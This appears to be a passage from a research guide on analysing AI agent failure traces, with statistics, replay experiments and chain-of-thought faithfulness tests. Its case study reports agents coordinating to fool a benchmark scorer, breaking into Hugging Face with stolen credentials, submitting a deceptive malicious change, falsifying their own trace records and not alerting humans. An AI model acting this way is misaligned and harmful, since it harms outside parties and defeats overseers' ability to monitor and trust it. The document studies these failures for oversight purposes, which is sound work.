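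3. The pattern holds among runs on the same task, so it doesn't just reflect harder tasks.
4. The agent makes the same error on new tasks.
5. Removing the supposed cause removes the failure.

A cluster can pass the early checks and fail the later ones. For example, two readers might agree that 40 agents never saved a file, even though the disk was full and no agent could have saved one.

### Agreement between readers

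Many lists of failure modes begin with open coding, a method from the social sciences. Readers start without fixed categories and write a short note, or code, for each thing they notice. A reader might write "planned to save, no call" on one trace and "claims file exists" on another, then group both under one code with a written definition. Grounded theory is the broader method of building an explanation from such codes.

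Zhao and colleagues note that researchers used grounded theory to produce MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (2025). MAST lists 14 ways that systems of cooperating agents fail, in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Six experts worked with traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and revised the definitions until agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

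Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two readers decide whether the agent stopped before saving in each of 100 failed traces:

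| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 10 | 5 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 80 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 traces, so pₒ is 0.90. Each reader says yes to 15% of the traces and no to 85%, so pₑ is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. Kappa is therefore 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61. If each reader said yes to half of the traces and they still disagreed on ten, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is lower for the rare failure because two readers who nearly always say no would agree on most traces by chance.

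MAST's developers built a model reader that matched experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). If both figures come from the same labels, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most of the 14 modes are absent from most traces. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST to new traces and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. It also notes that several modes can occur only when agents communicate. A system whose agents rarely exchange messages will therefore have few of these failures, even if its agents would cooperate badly when they did communicate.

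High kappas often come only after several rounds of labelling. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled a sample of 50 traces from a collection of 800 and reached 0.85 after five rounds. They agreed more easily that an agent's code contradicted its report than on failures that required judging the agent's thinking. Initial agreement in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between the finer categories were unclear. Discussion between rounds can improve the definitions, but the final score comes from people who remember the discussion. Giving the written definitions to someone new tests whether they are good enough on their own. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* came close to this by training a second annotator on separate examples, who then labelled 150 failures without seeing the earlier labels or a model's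 suggestions.

Some labels remain difficult even for experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents solving puzzles together, four experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of only 0.398 on a label for grounding errors, such as stating a count without confirming it. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reduced MAST to four broader categories and had three annotators label 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks. The annotators' kappa for the main category was 0.62, and all three chose the same step as the earliest point for a repair in 74% of runs.

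The readers also need to know the subject. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to create *BankerToolBench*, a set of 100 tasks for agents, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Bankers wrote the grading rubrics, most with more than 100 pass-or-fail criteria. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers considered none of its work ready for a client. Two programmers grading slide decks might have a high kappa even if they both approved decks that a banker would reject.

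Unlike in open coding, the experts behind a rubric like this choose the criteria before any agent runs. The rubric records outcomes in detail, but a failed criterion doesn't show what caused the failure. Lau and colleagues name inconsistency between an agent's files as a key obstacle. If the revenue in a slide deck differs from the revenue in the spreadsheet, the agent may have copied an old figure, changed the spreadsheet later or made up the number on the slide. Someone has to read the trace to find out which of these errors occurred.

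### Sorting unseen failures

Checking a description on failures that its author never saw is fairer than checking it on the dozen it was written from, because the author could adjust the wording until it fit those. Huang and colleagues did this for ProbeAgent, using failures they had set aside before grouping. In the main collection, the model that made the matches judged 88.5% of them correct. It checked them without the description, which makes the second judgement a little more independent, but a human check is better evidence.

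Huang and colleagues asked two people to check 30 failures chosen at random from those the model had matched. Each failure appeared twice, once with its assigned description and once with the description of a similar failure from another group. The annotators could read the whole trace but didn't know which description was the assigned one. They judged whether each description fit, answering yes, no or "insufficient information". One accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%.

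Including close alternatives makes this a much better test. An annotator who said yes to everything would accept all the assigned descriptions, and so would a careful annotator if the descriptions were vague enough to fit any failure. Rejecting most of the alternatives shows that the descriptions are fairly specific. Still, 30 failures is a small sample; for one annotator, 25 out of 30 gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of about 66% to 93%.

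The five alternatives that each annotator didn't reject could be mistakes, cases with too little evidence, or correct matches. ProbeAgent splits failures very finely, so two groups may describe the same error, and a failure from one would then fit the other's description. An analyst who runs this check should read the accepted alternatives, because they are good candidates for merging.

### Comparing runs on the same task

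A cluster's description can sort new failures accurately and still be mostly about the task. The clusters in *The Collaboration Tax* include one about assuming that a word fits, most common on a crossword task, and one about failing to confirm the layout of walls, most common on a maze. The labels alone don't show whether these are examples of one general habit of not checking or of unrelated difficulties.

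Task difficulty causes a similar problem when an analyst compares failed runs with successful ones. Anything that agents do more often on hard tasks will be more common in failed runs, even if it does no harm. In this invented example, one agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones:

| Tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 runs, 22 steps each | 10 runs, 20 steps each |
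| Hard | 10 runs, 66 steps each | 90 runs, 60 steps each |
| Average length | 26.4 steps | 56 steps |

The failed runs are shorter than the successful ones on both easy and hard tasks. Across all tasks, though, they are more than twice as long on average, because most of the failures are on hard tasks, which take longer whatever the result. An analyst who looked only at the overall average might wrongly conclude that agents fail by going round in circles.

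*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and suggested that stopping runs early could save computation on attempts that were going to fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 traces from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It found the same pattern within each agent, with failed runs 14% to 112% longer.

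They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks on which some agents succeeded and others failed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%). Stopping long runs, as suggested earlier, could therefore cut off attempts that were about to succeed on hard tasks.

The reversal doesn't show that longer runs are better. The runs compared on each task came from different agents, and the stronger agents may also be more thorough. Ruling this out would require comparing successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task.

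The same caution applies to the patterns described as more reliable than length. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). "Edits before reading the code" may be a failure mode. But each agent behaved much the same on simple and complex tasks, so the correlations mostly compare one agent with another and could mean only that weaker models tend to edit early. One agent solved 78% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on testing, so a habit that looks careless isn't always harmful.

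Measuring difficulty by the size of the required change is a poor substitute for comparing runs on the same task. Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved, 12 needed no more than ten changes in a single file, so an analyst who sorted tasks by size would have counted them as easy. The best agents found the right file every time. In ten of the 12, Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failure to poor judgement about where in the program to make the repair, or how far it should reach.

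To test a cluster such as "gives up after a permission error", the analyst should select tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, then count how often the behaviour occurs in the passing and failing runs. If it is just as common in the passing runs, it probably isn't causing the failures.

### Recurrence in new tasks

Comparing existing runs shows only what happened on tasks that somebody has already chosen. Huang and colleagues build new tasks to test an explanation for a failure. For each failure, a model proposes a trigger, the condition in the task that led to the error. A sibling task has the same trigger but a different setting. If an agent analysed a CSV file and never saved the result, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the answer as JSON. The subject, tools and file format change, but the agent still has to deliver a file after a calculation.

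The procedure has four steps:

1. **Build.** A model writes the sibling task, along with a checker and a reference solution.
2. **Validate.** The reference solution must pass and an agent that does nothing must fail. In a separate session, the model that wrote the task then looks for shortcuts, missing instructions and other faults.
3. **Run.** The same agent attempts the task, usually three times.
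4. **Judge.** A model decides whether the agent made the same error. A sibling counts once, however many attempts contain the error.

An error counts as "agent behaviour" if there are at least three siblings and it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. It is "task-specific" if it recurs in none, and "weak" if it falls anywhere in between.

The search produced 239 explanations, and 119 of them reached this stage before the budget ran out:

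| Result | Explanations | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Met the criterion for agent behaviour | 20 | 16.8% |
| Recurred weakly | 26 | 21.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only 21% met the criterion. A model wrote all 94 after reading the trace and the checker's feedback, so a plausible explanation of one failure is weak evidence of a general pattern.

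Nine attempts are too few to rule out an uncommon habit, however. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of attempts wherever the trigger is present. With three attempts at each of three siblings, the chance that the error never appears is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, and the explanation would then count as task-specific. The criterion for agent behaviour is also looser than it sounds, because one occurrence in three attempts is enough for a sibling to count. An error that occurs in 20% of attempts would appear in about 49% of siblings and would meet the criterion about 48% of the time. (Both calculations treat the attempts as independent.)

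Recurrence on sibling tasks doesn't confirm the trigger either. An agent that forgets to save files on all kinds of tasks will also forget on the siblings, whatever trigger the model proposed. Testing the trigger would require similar tasks that lack it, where the error should be rarer if the trigger is real.

The new tasks can have faults too. In 1,451 rounds of building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and the model's review rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 finished environments by hand, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. If a checker requires a particular order of fields that the instructions never mention, agents will keep failing for a reason unrelated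 to their behaviour.

Of ProbeAgent's 565 groups, 404 have no linked test and 161 have at least one, including 33 with a result on agent behaviour. The test results don't show that only 16.8% of the untested groups are real, because the tests examined explanations of individual failures and the 119 that reached testing weren't a random sample. A group whose members come from several unrelated tasks already has some evidence of recurrence. The results apply most directly to the 361 groups with one member, many of which are probably peculiar to one task. An untested cluster is best treated as a list of traces to examine, and it would be premature to retrain a model or rewrite an agent's instructions because of it.

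### Removing the supposed cause

The strongest check is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the failure goes away. In a simple example from 2025, Transluce installed missing packages in InterCode, and GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. Before that test, the missing packages were only one possible explanation for the failures.

An improvement after a repair can also be luck, because agents don't do the same thing every time. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed attempts from the start, with no changes and up to three tries each, and 6.9% succeeded. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer did no better (4.3%), nor did adding a second agent as a critic (3.7%). Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once when repeated three times, even with the model's temperature at 0.

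Some reruns succeeded without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it extracted lacked the weather records. A rerun had the same problem, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the scorer accepted the answer.

To separate repairs from luck, Luan and colleagues built a replay system. It records every response from the model and every tool result in the original run. During a replay, it returns those recorded responses until the run reaches a chosen step, then adds a correction and lets the agents continue live. Whatever changes afterwards can't be due to different decisions earlier in the run, although the model and the websites can still vary after that step. The results for the main methods were:

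| Method | Tries | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at a suspicious step, based on the symptom found there | 1 | 20.15% |
| Intervention at a random step, with no information about a symptom | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with no changes | up to 3 | 6.90% |

The targeted correction repaired 108 failures, compared with 20 for the random intervention. This is good evidence that the symptoms were useful for repairing failures. The comparison doesn't show whether the choice of step or the advice mattered more, because Luan and colleagues changed both. Nearly 80% of the failures remained after the targeted correction, so even a correctly identified symptom was often not the only problem. All the runs used one model, so other models may respond differently.

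The InterCode result would be more convincing with the same kind of control. Running GPT-4o again without the packages would show how much the solve rate varies between runs. If adding the packages caused the improvement, most of it should also be on tasks whose original traces contained a missing-package error.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex, also a coding model, on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard. In Transluce's own runs, the gap was 11.4 points. Transluce used a language model to compare failed runs by one model with successful runs by the other on the same task, which controls for difficulty. The comparisons showed that GPT-5.1 Codex often ran out of time during long processes, such as training a model or installing large packages, while GPT-5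 Codex was more prone to engineering mistakes, such as corrupting files.

Transluce concluded that GPT-5.1 Codex's regression from GPT-5 Codex probably came from timeouts. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, and the benchmark's prompt never mentioned a time limit. When Transluce removed every task on which either model had timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points.

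That is a reasonable hypothesis, but filtering out tasks that timed out gives much weaker evidence than rerunning them with more time. Timeouts depend partly on the model's behavior, so removing them can remove one model's failures and leave the other's. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks. Model A solves 50, and model B solves 40, including 30 that A also solves. When A can't solve a task, it submits a wrong answer, whereas B keeps trying until time runs out.

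Model B trails model A by 10 points overall. The only tasks without a timeout are the 40 that B solved, so after filtering, B leads by 100% to 75%, even though more time wouldn't help it solve any more tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex may be nothing like model B, but the filtered scores can't rule out a resemblance. The remaining tasks are also probably the quicker ones, and a model that leads on those may not lead on longer tasks.

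A direct test would run both models several times on every task, both with the original time limit and with one, say, twice as long. If the gap closes with the longer limit, lack of time caused it. If GPT-5.1 Codex still trails by about 11 points, it was running out of time on tasks it couldn't solve anyway. Telling both models the time limit would test a different explanation, that GPT-5.1 Codex chooses slow methods because it hasn't been told the limit.

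## A large case: the inquiry into the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them left one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and they began looking together for ways to fool the automatic scorer. On July 11, agents found a way into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The attack wound down over the next two days, as many runs ended and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

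OpenAI let three outside researchers study the traces: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relied on pattern searches and on models that read the traces. People or models chose the categories for grouping messages and motives, and the methodology appendix describes no clustering of embeddings.

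### Data and resources

The team had two records of the same events. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of short entries to post it. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other record was about 1,300 traces with the raw reasoning text, many of them millions of tokens long.

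The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and used roughly $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI to run models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. This was about $300 per trace, compared with 33p per trace in UK AISI's check for a single statement. However, the credits also paid for work on the message board and for reading every trace many times.

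OpenAI at first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, and had raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit. If the average trace were 5 million tokens long, reading all 1,300 traces once would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The higher limit made it practical to revise a rubric and rerun it many times in a day.

### Finding the right traces

During the first two visits, the team had only about 285 traces. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, the weaknesses that agents exploited, and the message board.

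Wijk and colleagues used the message board to measure what this selection had missed. They drew 100 random messages and had a model look for each one's author. Fifteen messages were about the attack, and the model matched only three of them to authors among the 285 traces. A more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. This is still weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for six out of 15 is about 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to authors in the collection. Allowing for some missed matches, the 285 traces contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

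A test like this requires a second record. With only the traces, the team could have sampled those its searches hadn't returned, but it couldn't have discovered agents whose traces OpenAI had never handed over.

On the third visit, OpenAI supplied the results of a simpler search. It returned every ExploitGym trace from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. Of the 1,196 matches, 1,074 came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model" and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier traces, which partly overlapped with these, the total was about 1,300.

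An exact string that every participant has to use is a nearly ideal search term, because it appears whatever the agent is trying to do. But OpenAI's first search had also included the board's address among its signs, so the difference was probably more in how OpenAI combined the signs, or in which traces it searched, than in the keywords.

Wijk and colleagues then tested the larger collection with 100 random messages. A model found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. It attributed six more to agents in the collection but could not find the action, mostly because the trace broke off early or a reset of the agent's container (its isolated working environment) had erased that part. The last had no known author. The team concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces recorded a bit over 90% of it. The first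 figure is reasonable but slightly higher than the sample alone supports, since the confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%.

The test can easily miss agents that posted little. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that posted a single message, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all. The test also covers only the main board. Agents communicated elsewhere too, including on outside services, although the team's scans suggest that these places carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

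The extra traces changed the findings. After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With a nearly complete collection, it could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow joint projects over several days. It also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own traces.

### Sorting the messages

The team first sorted the board with regular expressions. Agents had developed their own conventions, and many messages began with a word for their purpose, such as ASK, RESULT or HOLD. The patterns matched these words and put entries into six categories:

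| Category | Entries, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| File fragments | 972,978 (from 5,161 files) |
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Uncategorised | 75,169 |

Wijk and colleagues report that they could categorise about 93% of all entries on the board, but most of those were file fragments. Of the other entries in the table, the patterns sorted slightly less than half (70,288) and left 75,169 unsorted. The team suspects that most of the unsorted entries are also file fragments. If so, the patterns sorted a much larger share of the real messages.

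The patterns took little compute to run, but they could match only wording. For example, some agents set up programs that would post a message when the scorer read a certain file. The patterns found 351 such messages, but the researchers expect most to be false positives, because an agent that opened the file by accident would have set off the same message. Models wrote most of the patterns, and the researchers had no time to inspect each one.

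Sorting messages by subject was harder, because many made little sense on their own. The first message on the board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Its author wanted help because the target program discarded the output that the agent needed, which is clear from the trace but not from the message. An embedding of those words would probably have been of little use. The team therefore used the traces to interpret the messages:

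1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each trace one context window at a time. In each window, it picked out the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read, and summarised what they meant in context.
2. The team matched messages that some agents wrote with messages that others read.
3. A model drew up a list of 56 kinds of work, starting from the researchers' rough notes and revising it against the matched messages.
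4. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, assigned each message to one of the 56.
5. The researchers merged the 56 into a few broad groups.

This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the board contained. Some were duplicates, but more were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The model was also very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to alter traces from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the team sensibly combined the two groups rather than report separate totals that would have looked more precise than they were.

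Weighting by importance also made a difference. On the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack, but the figure was around 90% among messages that a model had rated highly important.

### Reading the reasoning

Wijk and colleagues ran twelve "classifier sweeps" over the traces, each looking for one kind of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol read every context window of every trace, listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. A second agent then read the highest-rated entries along with a random selection, went back to some of the traces, and wrote a report for the researchers.

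One sweep found about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Another sweep looked for agents that tried to alert a person to what was happening, or considered doing so. It returned ten results, of which the researchers judged three to six to be real. The agent did not alert anyone in any of these cases. Ten results were few enough for people to weed out the false ones easily, but the sweep may have missed others.

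The wording of the rubric affected some results a lot. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their traces, though it seems to have interpreted this narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

The team also had a model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags:

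| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or recordings of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the counts don't separate these motives well. When the model had to pick one main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for around 60% and solutions or recordings for roughly 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they think these two motives are often ambiguous. Still, the order is plausible, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to find.

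In a smaller check of 10 to 30 traces, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some hesitated on ethical grounds, and one declined to take part, but these concerns rarely changed what agents did. These findings rely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their actions.

The 700 agents that took part read the same board, passed on the same discoveries and gave one another assignments, so their failures were not independent. As evidence of how often agents would do this in separate runs, the attack is closer to a single event than to 700.

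### Errors by the model readers

The model readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and three people could check only a small part. Some of the errors they found were simple. One model left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented the differences it reported between two collections of traces.

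More seriously, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under an innocent description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, another instance replied that the first review might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

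If the model reading the 1,300 traces consistently excused agents, its errors would not partly cancel out as random mistakes do. Every count of deception would be too low, and a second reading by the same model would repeat the error. This makes one of the inquiry's more reassuring findings, that agents very rarely wrote about evading detection by people, less certain than most. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which gives the finding some support.

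GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the models would sabotage this inquiry but expects that to change in future ones.

Running a model from another developer on even a small sample of the traces would have been a useful check. It might well have been credulous too, but the researchers could have examined the traces on which the two models disagreed. They could also have measured the bias by comparing Sol's output with people's labels for some deceptive actions.

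### Gaps and false entries in the records

In about 7% of these traces, agents had falsified some tool records. This violates the assumption behind most trace analysis that a trace accurately records what the agent did. A sweep found 96 such traces, and the true number is probably higher, since the researchers came across several cases that it had missed. An earlier sweep for deception had not detected this practice at all.

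All the false records the team found were small, obvious tests. The team saw no agent use them to hide a larger action or succeed in altering earlier parts of the trace. This is somewhat reassuring, but a skilful falsification would be hard to detect from the trace. To rule one out, an analyst needs a second record that the agent couldn't change, such as the logs of the server that received its commands.

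The message board could serve as a second record for some purposes, but it was not entirely safe either. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and think agents probably did not alter the board in any important way.

The traces also had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them. It found points where an agent saw the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and assumed the messages in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at message 100 and 14:30 at message 160, the estimate for message 120 would be 14:10.

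To test this, the team hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 cases, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. Where they are sparse, or near the start or end of a trace, an estimate can be off by hours, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack from day to day, but they can't always show which of two agents made a discovery first.

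### Scope and time

The Indian Express questions how much the inquiry could establish, since OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the scope to the week of the attack and admitted the researchers for only a few days. The official scope began on June 26, but almost all the traces dated from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern, which matter a great deal for judging whether the failure will recur.

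OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind most of the attack, so the team also couldn't test a suspected cause by removing it and rerunning the model. Wijk and colleagues argue that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The explanation is convincing, and many agents gave it in their reasoning, but nobody has shown what the same model would do in a secure environment with only solvable tasks.

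The researchers defend their reliance on models by saying that a similar inquiry without them would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They are clearly right. If the average trace were 5 million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 150 years of full-time work to read them all. One of the researchers half-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones, and they acknowledge that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors.

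This reply explains why models did the reading, but not why people had so little time to check it. OpenAI extended the inquiry twice beyond the two days it first planned, and the last extension produced the nearly complete set of traces. The team still had no time to read and use much of the output from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures, or to check the motives assigned to the 100 agents. At an hour per agent, checking those motives would have taken one person about two and a half weeks.

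## What reasoning text shows about how an agent thinks

In the Hugging Face inquiry, a model assigned motives to 100 agents based on what they had written. A motive is a claim about why an agent acted, which goes well beyond the claim that several agents wrote similar things. An analyst with a cluster of reasoning text can draw three inferences from it, each harder to establish than the last:

1. These texts are alike.
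2. These runs contain the same error.
3. The same internal process produced them.

High cosine similarity shows that the texts are alike, at least by one embedding model's measure. To show that the runs contain the same error, an analyst has to read the traces and check that the error recurs on new tasks. Even if two runs pass all of these checks, the model may have reached the error through different internal computations in each.

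### Same words, different causes

Suppose two agents add up the amounts in sales.csv and stop without saving the requested report.txt. Both write, "The total is 250, so the task is complete." The request no longer influences agent A at this step because it came hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. Agent B still registers the request, but stops because its training rewarded correct totals whether or not there was a file. A reminder to save the file would help agent A but probably not agent B, even though their sentences have a cosine similarity of 1. Agent C, with the same training as B, might write, "Nobody will open the report, so I'll skip it," which looks different from B's text but has the same cause.

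*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of three models on tasks that required faithfulness to a source. When GPT-4o departed from the source, its reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but it replaced the assigned task with a safety assessment. The paper attributes the shared failure to different "reasoning mechanisms", but the evidence shows only that the two models wrote different things. GPT-4o may have made a similar safety assessment without writing it down.

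A word's meaning can also change during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 at successive points in its training in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about how a scenario is graded or monitored from outside its story. As training went on, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to this oversight. An embedding of "the watchers may check this" would be the same early and late in training, even if "the watchers" meant characters in the story at first and graders later. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed these terms only after extensive manual review.

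### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Reasoning text is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the action. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again, this time beginning with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model didn't choose.
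3. If the model switches to C, they assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switches for which it does. Some switches will happen by chance, because almost any change to a prompt can change an answer. If a model switches to the hinted option in 20% of cases, and an irrelevant change would have caused the same switch in 2%, about one switch in ten has nothing to do with the hint.

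In the best-known study, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models acknowledged in their reasoning the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The share of those runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

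How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Across all 12 models, it acknowledged 53.9% of hints that tested sycophancy (a tendency to agree with a suggested answer) and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A faithfulness score for one kind of influence therefore poorly predicts the score for another.

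Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. When Young applied three acknowledgement classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgements in their answers, although the gap may exist because answers are shorter. Either way, an outside analyst who can read only the visible commentary will miss many influences that the raw reasoning mentions.

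*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find a sound argument for it. If the text reports that argument accurately, it omits what prompted the reconsideration but still gives the reason for the answer. A low score on a hint test therefore shows that reasoning text is incomplete, not that the rest of it is invented. The text can also name a hint that had no influence.

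Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning text short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. According to Young, they found the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. Editing the text this way tests whether it contributed to the answer, while a hint test checks whether the text reports a known influence.

### Cues in tool results

An agent is more likely to pick up a bias from an email or a file than from a professor's opinion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted such cues in 5,000 prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*. In one scenario, a model had to comment on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees and also received evidence of the user's political views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference. It appeared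 in the user's message or, with identical wording, in the result of a tool call.

The main measure is unverbalised adoption, the share of answers that follow the cue although the reasoning never states a decision to do so:

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

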